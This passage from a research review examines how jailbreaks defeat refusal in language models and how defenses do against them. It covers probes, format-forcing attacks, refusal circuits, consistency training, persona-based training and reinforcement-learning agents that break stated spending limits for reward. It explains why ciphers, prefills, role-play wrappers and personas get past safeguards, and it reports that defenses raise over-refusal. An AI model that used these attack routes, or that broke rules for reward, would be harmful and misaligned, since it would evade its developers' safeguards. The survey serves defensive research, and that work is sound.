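Adding DPO to HARC lowered the code attack's success rate to 6% on Llama and 19% on Qwen. But on Qwen it raised the success rate of automatic rewriting from 14% to 35%, so a change that helps with one presentation can weaken protection against another. Fine-tuning an open model on about 160 harmful examples was also enough to undo HARC.

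### Do probes recognize unfamiliar jailbreaks?

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested transfer across a wider range of jailbreaks. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts, which probably include the plain requests. For each of five open models, they trained probes to predict from the prompt's last token whether the attempt would succeed.

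They then repeated the training, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful methods and testing the probe on it. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50%. The ranges for left-out methods cover the averages for three kinds of probe, one linear and two nonlinear.

| Model | Methods seen in training | Left-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | at least 70 | 47–61 |
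| Llama-3.1-8B | over 80 | 55–62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | over 80 | 55–64 |
| Ministral 8B | over 80 | 74–79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | at least 70 | 41–51 |

The probes transferred fairly well only on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. On the other models, the probes often did little better than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, though they note that the probes may have missed a universal feature.

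Another explanation is that the probes learned to recognize the methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on about 40%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by identifying the method and learning how often it worked. That would not help with an unfamiliar method, even if all the methods weakened refusal in the same way. Training and testing on methods with similar success rates would reduce this problem.

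Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to edit activations while models answered plain harmful requests. With one kind of nonlinear probe, they raised the average compliance rate from 21.0% to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%. The features detected by the probes therefore affect compliance, but the test doesn't show that different jailbreaks change those features.

A probe that detects harm in direct requests can also miss it in jailbreaks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapts to its target. A second probe separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts, so it was largely detecting topics.

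Probes can transfer well when the attacks share a more obvious feature. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model is processing for another user. Probes trained on one of six types of injection transferred to the other five, though training on all six worked much better. These probes detected signs of an attack, which may be similar even when the harmful requests and their effects on refusal differ.

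Probes tested on deployed systems have had mixed results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with about 7,000 exchanges in which people sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the best design varied with the type of data, and adversarial prompts evaded every probe more than 1% of the time. Neither result separately measures how well a probe handles a type of presentation left out of its training, but the Claude result suggests that one detector can handle many presentations within a narrow subject.

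Ball and colleagues' successful transfer is compatible with Kirch and colleagues' failed transfer. Different presentations may interfere with refusal at different points but often weaken the same later signal. A vector that strengthens that signal could then stop many jailbreaks, while a probe that learned the features of one type would miss the others. A shared later signal may still not be enough for a defense, since HARC found little harm in the code prompts to connect to refusal.

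The route may also depend on the model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared the likely openings of answers before and after nine kinds of attack. In Gemma 4, 76% of the risky openings had not been likely for the original request. In Qwen 3.8, 57% had already been likely but became risky only in the context of the attack. The paper treats these as observable patterns rather than causes. A result from one model may therefore not apply to another, even for the same attacks.

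### How asking for a single letter suppresses refusal

Changing the answer format can leave the question almost untouched, whereas personas and rewriting change many things at once. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also made open-ended versions by removing the answer choices and rewording the questions where necessary.

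Llama-3.1-8B refused the open-ended questions in about 10% of attempts, and Qwen3-8B in about 1%. Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions it usually refused in open-ended form. It also answered the multiple-choice versions of those questions correctly about as often as it did the others.

The researchers followed the decision through the layers with a tuned lens, which estimates what token the model would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The table shows where the relevant probabilities rose.

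| Change | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely, multiple choice | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Refusal token becomes likely, open-ended | 11–25 | 16–35 |

For open-ended questions, the probability of a typical first word of a refusal grew gradually. For multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero while the probability of the correct letter rose suddenly. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that it usually refused, about 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, and 0.03 for harmless text. The difference between the two question formats was much smaller in Qwen.

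The instruction to reply with only a letter lowered Llama's probability of beginning with the refusal word more than the answer choices did. That probability was about 50% when the choices were present but nothing required a one-letter reply. The instruction cut it to about 5%, whether placed in the system message or the user's turn, and the effect held across three wordings.

Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusal. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

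These heads can only be part of the explanation. Most of them are in layers 24 to 31, but the multiple-choice prompts already looked less like refused requests at layer 11, and disabling later heads can't undo that difference. The rise to 5% is also small, and other tokens must together become more likely when a letter becomes less likely. The experiment shows that the format instruction suppresses refusal more clearly than it shows how.

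Changing the format may also change the intent of the request. A single-letter answer reveals less than a written explanation, so a model could reasonably answer one version and refuse the other. A matched test would use equally hazardous content in both formats and measure how useful the answers are to someone trying to cause harm.

*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect for requests written in structured formats for data or settings. Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmful requests in JSON, YAML and TOML than in prose with matching words, but XML did not reduce refusal. Adding the average activation difference between structured and ordinary text to the model's activations also reduced refusal. The effect on refusal rates appeared in two other models, though one family tended to evade the question instead of complying.

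This small study is weaker evidence for a separate route. The format direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, but the two could still have a shared effect on later layers. Structure alone also can't be the explanation, because XML was an exception. A useful next step would be to restore the usual refusal signal while keeping the format unchanged.

### Finding the circuit

To show that jailbreaks work by separate routes, researchers would need to find the parts of the model that each one depends on. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behavior. To support a claim that they have found one, researchers should name the components, show that editing them changes the behavior more than editing comparable parts does, and repeat the result on prompts they didn't use to find the circuit.

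In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-2 7B for a circuit through which optimized suffixes defeat refusal. They used 100 prompts to find connections that made the model begin its reply with an agreeable word, then tested those connections on 50 other prompts. The circuit contained about 80,000 connections, or 5% of the model's roughly 1.6 million.

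The circuit was removed while the model chose its first token, then restored for the rest of the answer. The table gives the percentage of test prompts refused.

| First token | Hacking and theft | Broader set of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 28 | 30 |
| Circuit found using one answer token removed | 36 | 54 |
| Circuit found using three answer tokens removed | 48 | 80 |

The circuit affected refusal, but a random first token also had a substantial effect, so the paper's figure of an 80% reduction in attack success overstates the circuit's contribution. Removing the circuit throughout the answer made the model produce nonsense, and the researchers did not check whether it could still handle ordinary tasks without the circuit. The study meets the requirement for new prompts, but a circuit of 80,000 connections is too broad to be a clear explanation. The study also tested only one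 type of attack, so its results can't show whether other types use the same connections.

Two studies narrowed the search to attention heads. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that moves a phrase inviting the model to continue. They found that some heads in Llama-2 7B supported refusal and others supported continuation. On AdvBench, strengthening three refusal heads cut attack success from 16.0% to 4.4%, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The effects had the same direction on two other datasets. But they limited answers to 32 tokens, so they could have missed later refusals or harmful details.

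*ASGuard* (2025) identified heads associated with past-tense jailbreaks. Adjusting their activations reduced attack success from 42% to 13%. Adjusting ten random heads outside the proposed circuit reduced it to 25%, which is over half of that reduction. Both studies provide causal evidence about specific components, but each does so for only one presentation.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives the most complete account of how such components work together. Frank compared matched controls with requests that models tend to refuse, including harmful requests and requests about topics censored in China. In three small models, Frank found a "gate" head in a middle layer that helps start a refusal, and later heads that amplify it. Disabling the gate reduced the refusal-related output of most of the later heads tested.

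The gate alone has only a small effect. Swapping its output between matched prompts closed 1.1% to 8.5% of the gap in how strongly the models favored an ordinary answer. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 33 refusals out of 33 before any edit, 32 after editing the gate, and 8 after editing ten heads spread across layers. Refusal therefore seems to depend on many components.

Frank then tested whether a cipher taught through examples in the prompt affected this circuit. The cipher reduced the gate's measured influence by about 99% in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Qwen3-8B. In Phi-4-mini, the gate is in layer 13, but a signal associated with harmful content rose only in layers 24 to 29. This signal may have formed too late to reach the gate, although it could also reflect decoding of the cipher.

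Restoring the gate's normal output in Phi produced 58 apparent refusals out of 120 requests, compared with none under the cipher alone. The same repair produced none in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plain text. An automated test counted these refusals, so human readers need to check the result.

Frank's study comes closest to meeting the standard for a circuit, because it names components, tests how they affect one another and confirms the main results on a larger set of prompts. It still leaves out much of the computation, and it tests only one alternative presentation, a cipher. No study here has mapped the circuits for several jailbreaks in the same model and tested whether a repair that stops one also stops the others. Until someone does, transfer between jailbreaks is evidence that they exploit a common weakness, but not that they do so by the same internal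 route.

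## Can training make refusal depend on intent instead of presentation?

Developers don't need to know which internal route a jailbreak takes in order to train against it. They can put harmful requests into role-plays and other wrappers, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the results. The trouble is that this data doesn't show the model why it should refuse. Suppose a training set looks like this:

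| | No wrapper | Role-play wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless request | Answer | No examples |

A model could fit this data by basing refusal on the request in each prompt, or by refusing every role-play and considering the request only in unwrapped prompts. Refusing every role-play may be easier to learn, because wrappers repeat distinctive wording while harmful requests vary. The wrapper then becomes a refusal trigger, like those Xue and colleagues studied. Learning to refuse familiar wrappers also wouldn't necessarily lead the model to refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar one.

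### Copying the answer to the unwrapped request

Consistency training uses a model's refusal of a direct request as the target for the wrapped version, since the same answer suits both. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two forms of it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open Gemma models.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The model first answers the clean prompt, which has no wrapper. The researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt, by minimizing

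BCT loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token t of the answer to the clean prompt. The loss falls as that answer becomes more probable.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the residual stream and ignores the answer:

ACT loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h is the activation vector in the model being trained, and h₀ is the original model's vector for the clean prompt. The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the clean vector is (2, 1) and the wrapped one is (5, 5), the loss is 3² + 4² = 25. Since h₀ stays fixed, training can lower the loss only by moving the wrapped vector towards the clean one.

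Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. When they copied the clean prompt's activations into the wrapped prompt at every layer, Gemma 2 2B resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at one layer raised the rate only to 65%.

For jailbreaks, they wrapped HarmBench requests in role-plays, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The attack tests used wrapped requests from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and jailbreak attempts from WildGuard's test set. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and from WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts imitate the style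 of jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuard | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

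BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but Gemini also stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. Its answer rate fell less on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. In all five models, BCT reduced answers to the jailbreak-style prompts more than answers to XSTest, though the difference was small in three of them. One would expect this if the models had partly learned to refuse jailbreak wrappers. Every target in the jailbreak training was a refusal, so the data had no examples of answering a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper, which is also the empty cell in the table at the start of this section.

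The method doesn't require that gap, because BCT could also train a model to give its usual helpful answer to a wrapped harmless request. Irpan and colleagues left out such data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding it would reduce over-refusal. They also chose each method's learning rate by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other BCT settings were slightly less safe but refused less often. The harmless test sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so small differences between methods mean little.

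Learning to be consistent with itself may not be why a model improves after BCT. Training on refusals written by an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, doesn't teach self-consistency, but it still reduced attack success on ClearHarm to 11.2%. On Gemma 3 4B, it worked much better than BCT, with an attack success rate of 3.9% compared with 33.7% for BCT. Much of the benefit may come from practice at refusing wrapped requests, whoever wrote the refusals.

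ACT had fewer side effects but was less reliable. It cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on Gemma 2 27B from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing helpful answers, but on Gemma 3 27B only from 76.4% to 56.3%. When a wrapper adds text after the request, the wrapped and unwrapped prompts may share only their closing tokens, which leaves ACT little to match.

The two methods also change a model differently. In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike, but its activations on the two kinds of prompt moved further apart. A model can therefore behave consistently without processing both prompts in the same way.

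### Which part of the model should be consistent?

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more methods and compared all four.

| Method | What training matches | Measure of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The answer | Cross-entropy, as in the BCT loss above |
| ACT | The residual stream | Mean squared distance |
| MLPCT | Intermediate values in each multilayer perceptron | Cosine distance |
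| AttCT | How each attention head divides its attention among tokens | Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical |

Averaged over five open models, AttCT reduced jailbreaks the most, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. After BCT training on jailbreaks, 51% of ClearHarm attacks on Gemma 3 27B succeeded, compared with 49% before. This was surprising because Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to cut the attack success rate on the same model from 76.4% to 11.0%. The different starting rates suggest that the tests were not equally hard. The training also differed, since Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices and Irpan and colleagues adjusted the attention weights themselves. The conflicting results show that BCT's success depends on details that neither paper isolates.

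BCT did much better when the attack affected the answer directly. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the assistant's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement, and the model continues it. BCT eliminated the extra compliance that these openings caused. The other three methods had almost nothing to learn from, because the clean and attacked prompts are identical until the supplied words begin.

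BCT also generalized well from a single persona. Gautam and colleagues filled prompts with innocuous biographical facts that together pointed to a particular person, which can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 such prompts about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary examples, and tested it on 44 personas. The model no longer took on any of the identities, including the 43 that were new to it, and its answers under harmless personas did not get worse. However, none of the four methods stopped a version of the attack that put the facts after the question, so a model that learns to ignore many personas in one position can apparently still be vulnerable to them in another.

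AttCT tests the idea that a wrapper works by drawing attention away from what matters in the prompt. Better refusal after AttCT is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it, because retraining attention also changes other things. Gautam and colleagues measured those changes in Gemma 3 4B, using 300 questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT all shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different direction. Blocking the shift at a middle layer removed nearly all of each method's benefit. Copying one middle-layer activation from an internally trained model into the original model recovered 78% of the gain on questions that only the trained model had answered correctly.

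These results place the effect of training in the residual stream, at least for sycophancy. To show that attention to a wrapper causes compliance, an experiment has to keep the weights and the wrapped prompt the same, replace only the attention pattern with the one from the direct request, and check whether the model refuses.

### How a consistency penalty can backfire

Consistency training treats the model's answer to the clean request as correct. In reinforcement learning there may be no such answer to copy, so a developer might instead reward the model for doing equally well on every version of a request. Wang and colleagues, who use separate notation for intent and presentation, show why this can go wrong.

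Some versions of a task are easy to score. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, for example. Open-ended versions, including those in jailbreak templates, need a language model as judge, and the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Let Rₐ be the model's error on the checkable version and Rₒ its error on the open-ended one. (Wang and colleagues use negative reward, but error rates are easier to follow.) The obvious objective adds a penalty for any gap between them:

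loss = ½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training moves the weights against the gradient of this loss, which is

[½ + (λ/2)(Rₐ − Rₒ)]·∇Rₐ + [½ − (λ/2)(Rₐ − Rₒ)]·∇Rₒ

A positive number in front of ∇Rₐ means this part of the update reduces errors on the checkable version, and a negative number means it increases them. Suppose the model makes errors on 10% of checkable prompts and 60% of open-ended ones, and λ is 4. The number in front of ∇Rₐ is ½ + 2 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.5. The penalty now pushes the model to do worse on the checkable prompts, which it handles well, because that also narrows the gap. Similarly, a model that refuses direct requests but answers wrapped ones could become consistent by answering both.

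Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), their remedy, treats the checkable version as a fixed anchor:

loss = ½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + λ(Rₒ − sg[Rₐ])²

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient. It tells the training procedure to use the current value of Rₐ as a constant, so the penalty can't shrink by making Rₐ worse. ACT holds the clean activations fixed for the same reason. With the invented numbers, the coefficients are:

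| Penalty | In front of ∇Rₐ (checkable) | In front of ∇Rₒ (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| AIR | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A negative coefficient means that training can worsen the checkable version, but it won't necessarily do so, because both versions use the same weights and an update that improves open-ended answers may also improve checkable ones. Wang and colleagues prove that once λ exceeds 1/(Rₒ − Rₐ), which is 2 in the example, some change to the weights lowers the total loss and worsens the checkable version, unless the two gradients are parallel. Their proof for AIR covers only the penalty, so anchor performance could still fall as a side effect of the rest of training.

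When the open-ended score is the better one, AIR's penalty pushes it down, on the assumption that the model has found a way to fool the judge. The penalty therefore also holds back real improvements.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral and math tasks. Their base method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives their strict score, the percentage of requests for which the model handled every version correctly. The new prompts came from different language models and procedures than the training prompts.

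| Training | Safety, familiar prompts | Safety, new prompts | Math, familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with symmetric penalty | 35.4 | 8.8 | 60.7 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The symmetric penalty hurt safety badly and math only slightly, as the theory predicts, since a program can check most of the math answers in any format. AIR's gain on new safety prompts is large. However, the scores combine all versions of a request, so they don't directly show that the symmetric penalty harmed the checkable versions. The main results also leave out over-refusal, and a model that refused more requests of every kind could score well on harmful ones.

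With AIR, the average distance between the model's activations for different versions of a request and their shared center also fell, from 86.5 to 71.5. This could mean that the model had come to treat the versions as the same request, but the distance would shrink too if the activations for all requests had moved closer together.

### The same wrappers for harmful and harmless requests

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents WIFA, a method that puts 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of wrapper: academic research, fiction, safety consulting, hypothetical discussion, a role without rules, an immoral persona, and restrictions on how the model may phrase its answer. Because harmful and harmless requests share the same wrappers, a wrapper alone no longer predicts whether the model should refuse.

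As in BCT, the target is the model's own response to the unwrapped request, but the model must first restate that request between two markers, which is a very short form of reasoning. The full set has 5,750 examples, including 500 unwrapped harmful requests with plain refusals.

Wu and colleagues removed parts of this design to see which mattered. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rates in percent. The harmful prompts are SORRY-Bench requests in five reworded forms, and the harmless ones, which models tend to refuse, come from OR-Bench.

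| Training data | Reworded harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| Wrapped harmful requests only | 38.7 | 65.6 |
| Plus unwrapped harmless requests | 40.8 | 72.7 |
| Plus wrapped harmless requests | 43.6 | 76.0 |
| Plus unwrapped harmless requests, with restating | 47.5 | 52.9 |
| Plus wrapped harmless requests, with restating (WIFA) | 63.6 | 69.7 |

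Training on harmful requests alone made the model refuse far more harmless ones, as expected. Surprisingly, adding harmless requests in the same wrappers made over-refusal worse, so balancing the wrappers isn't enough to prevent over-refusal in general. This doesn't refute the idea that models learn to refuse wrappers, because over-refusal was measured on OR-Bench prompts, which have no wrappers. A direct test would measure refusals of harmless requests inside familiar and new wrappers.

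Plain WIFA training left the model overcautious, so Wu and colleagues developed two ways to improve it. WIFA-Boost adds a second stage of training on the same harmful examples and the original harmless requests without wrappers. Mixing the two stages lowered refusal of reworded harmful requests from 63.7% to 54.0%, and reversing them lowered it to 22.2%, about the same as before training.

The alternative, A-GCRT, trains on several versions of a request at once. After the model has restated the request, the method computes a score s for each version: the highest score (logit) that the model gives to a word that typically opens a refusal, minus the highest for a word that typically opens an answer. A positive s means that the model leans towards refusing. Two terms then join the usual fine-tuning loss:

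variance loss = average of (s − s̄)²

anchor loss = max(0, m − s̄) if the request is harmful, or max(0, m + s̄) if it is harmless

Here s̄ is the average score over three wrapped versions, and m is a margin, set to 5. The variance loss penalizes disagreement between versions, and the anchor loss specifies which decision they should agree on. Some invented scores show why the method needs both:

| Scores for three versions | Variance loss | Anchor loss if harmful | Anchor loss if harmless |
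|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| −6, −6, −6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

A model that answered every version of a harmful request would have zero variance loss. Wang and colleagues found this weakness in symmetric penalties, and the anchor loss guards against it. Over-refusal was 74.5% with the variance loss alone, 48.7% with the anchor loss alone, and 17.4% with both, compared with 25.7% for the original model.

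The overall results for Qwen look like a choice between safety and helpfulness. WIFA-Boost raised refusal of reworded harmful requests from 22.1% to 63.7%, but over-refusal also rose, from 25.7% to 56.0%. A-GCRT reached only 46.7% on harmful requests while reducing over-refusal. Earlier, HARC had also improved both measures, by linking a model's harm and refusal signals. The averages look less impressive when one separates the five kinds of rewording (refusal rates in percent):

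| Rewording | Original | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher (shifted letters) | 10.2 | 91.4 | 97.3 |
| Slang | 49.5 | 75.2 | 56.1 |
| Technical terms | 50.5 | 69.5 | 49.8 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.2 | 59.3 | 20.9 |
| Logical appeal | 0.0 | 23.2 | 9.3 |

About 70% of A-GCRT's average gain comes from the cipher, and that part of the gain may not be real. The Qwen model that judged the responses counted 10.2% of the original model's responses to cipher prompts as refusals, while GPT-4o counted 97.7% in the same kind of test. The small model probably produced garbled text that Qwen counted as help and GPT-4o did not. With GPT-4o as judge, A-GCRT's average rose from 48.2% to 59.4%, less than half the improvement that Qwen found.

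The drop in over-refusal is better supported in one respect, since it also appeared when GPT-4o graded the responses (from 23.2% to 16.6%). But it depends heavily on the margin setting. Over-refusal was 29.3% with a margin of 2.5 instead of 5, and 61.3% with a margin of 10. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 10.7% to 16.3%. A-GCRT also raised over-refusal on OR-Bench in the other two models, from 30.9% to 38.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.1% to 28.5% in Mistral-7B.

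The most useful test of generalization used 15 attack types that were absent from the training data. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Original | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 9.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.5 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

Several of these attacks use well-known personas that have no rules, which closely resemble two of the training wrappers. Past-tense questions are a harder test because they reword the request and add no wrapper. Their success rate on Qwen fell from 29.0% to 4.5% with WIFA-Boost and to 11.5% with A-GCRT. On Mistral it fell less, from 32.0% to 17.0% with WIFA-Boost and to 25.5% with A-GCRT. One persona still worked on Mistral 74% of the time after A-GCRT, and cipher attacks succeeded somewhat more often on Qwen and Llama after WIFA-Boost.

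So the training carries over to unfamiliar presentations, though unevenly. The test can't show how much of this comes from WIFA's design, because Wu and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals on these attacks. Ordinary training on wrapped harmful requests might also have made many of the attacks less successful.

### Training a safe character

Role-play jailbreaks give a model a new character, so another possible defense is to make its usual character harder to displace. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models mainly on the opinions and choices of a fictional person who is honest, kind and principled.

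The researchers had a large model, Qwen3-Max, play this character and answer about 600 questions from two personality tests and a survey of social values. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations, so that the trained model wouldn't just learn to fill in questionnaires. For example, a statement about making friends easily became a story about moving to a new neighborhood and receiving an invitation from a neighbor. The researchers added 240 harmful questions, which the character declined to answer, citing its principles. The training data omits the character's description, so a model has to pick up the character from the answers.

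For comparison, they trained each model on ordinary conversations and conventional refusals of the same 240 questions, with about the same total amount of text. The table shows percentages for ordinary and safe-role training. The first pair of columns covers harmful questions in English jailbreak templates, the second covers prefill attacks, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered in full.

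| Model | Templates, ordinary | Templates, safe role | Prefill, ordinary | Prefill, safe role | Harmless answered, ordinary | Harmless answered, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 3.9 | 1.5 | 65.1 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 30.1 | 13.7 | 42.6 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 26.2 | 27.0 | 41.3 | 19.6 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| LRC-4B, base | 59.7 | 48.4 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
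| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 51.3 | 55.3 | 17.2 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 1.3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 56.8 | 66.4 |

Safe-role training helped base models most clearly against prefill attacks. A conventional refusal may depend on its opening words and so fail when an attacker replaces them. Pang and colleagues argue that a character's values can influence the whole answer. The method also reduced over-refusal in most models, although even the best base model still failed to fully answer nearly half of the harmless questions.

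The results are much weaker for the two instruct models, which had already been through chat training and are closer to what developers deploy. Ordinary refusal training protected both better against jailbreak templates than safe-role training did, which left Qwen3-4B at 7.2% on the English templates, the same as before. Pang and colleagues suggest that chat training had already given these models a character, which the new one had to displace. That would fit the idea of the assistant as one character among many, but they infer this explanation from training curves and from how consistently the models answered personality questions.

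It is also unclear how much the character itself contributed. The safe-role data differed from the ordinary data in both its conversations and the wording of its refusals, and the refusals that explained the character's principles may account for much of the improvement. Researchers could test this by swapping the two kinds of refusal while keeping the conversations the same. On LRC-4B, putting the character's description in the system message reduced average attack success only from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% after safe-role training. But the prompted model had no refusal examples to learn from, so this comparison doesn't isolate the character's effect either.

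### When agents learn to respect limits

A similar problem arises for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent that learns to stay within a spending limit in one workflow should still do so when the setting, the wording or the amount changes. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied this with tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent can complete more work by making more requests to an outside service than its instructions allow.

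Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the work taught the agent to break rules, even when most tasks offered no advantage for doing so. With such conflicts in a quarter of the training tasks, the agent profited from a violation in 97.9% of attempts on the outside-service task after 128 updates. The remedy was a fixed penalty for any violation during the task:

reward = task reward − λ × (1 if the agent broke a rule, otherwise 0)

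If the best permitted strategy earns 0.6 and the best violation earns 0.9, following the rules earns more only when the penalty λ is greater than 0.3. Shen used a penalty of 1. The agent received no demonstrations of permitted strategies and had to find them by trial and error.

The safer behavior carried over to new scenarios, wordings and permission limits. Agents also adapted when the instructions allowed more, which suggests that they had learned to follow the limit rather than to avoid the outside service. In the hardest transfer test, Shen trained an agent on limits to resource use, then gave it 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the evidence it needed kept changing. This agent and one trained on task reward alone both did all of the work, but the first completed 89.1% of it without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the second. Rule-breaking also carried over to new tasks, so transfer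 is useful only if training has rewarded the right behavior.

Gautam and colleagues found a case of safety training failing across tasks in conversations rather than tool use. Some models give increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. BCT taught Gemma 3 27B to stay calm, lowering its average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but attack success on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is useful when a user rejects its answers but harmful when the request itself is harmful.

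The main difference is that Shen's training and test tasks both required agents to check what the instructions permitted and stay within it, while BCT trained the model to copy particular calm answers and the test then required it to stop cooperating. In Shen's training, any violation was penalized, so agents could not avoid the penalty by learning a single way of behaving. Shen's instructions also stated the limits openly, but a harmful request seldom comes with a reminder of the rule against it. An agent could therefore learn to respect a written limit in any wording without getting better at recognizing a harmful request inside a wrapper.

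## Does reasoning before answering help?

Harmful requests rarely include the rule against them, but a model with room to reason before answering could work out which rule applies. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1, first work through the request in a written chain of thought, which developers often hide from users. If someone asks how people used to cut down stop signs, the model might write that an answer would give instructions for vandalism, and then refuse.

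Reasoning before answering could plausibly help, because models don't seem to use all the information they have about harm when they decide whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Under role-play, the harm signal is weak by the assistant-start tokens, where a model that doesn't reason has to choose the first word of its answer. A chain of thought lets the model write down what the user wants and use that text when it begins the answer.

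### Training on reasoned refusals

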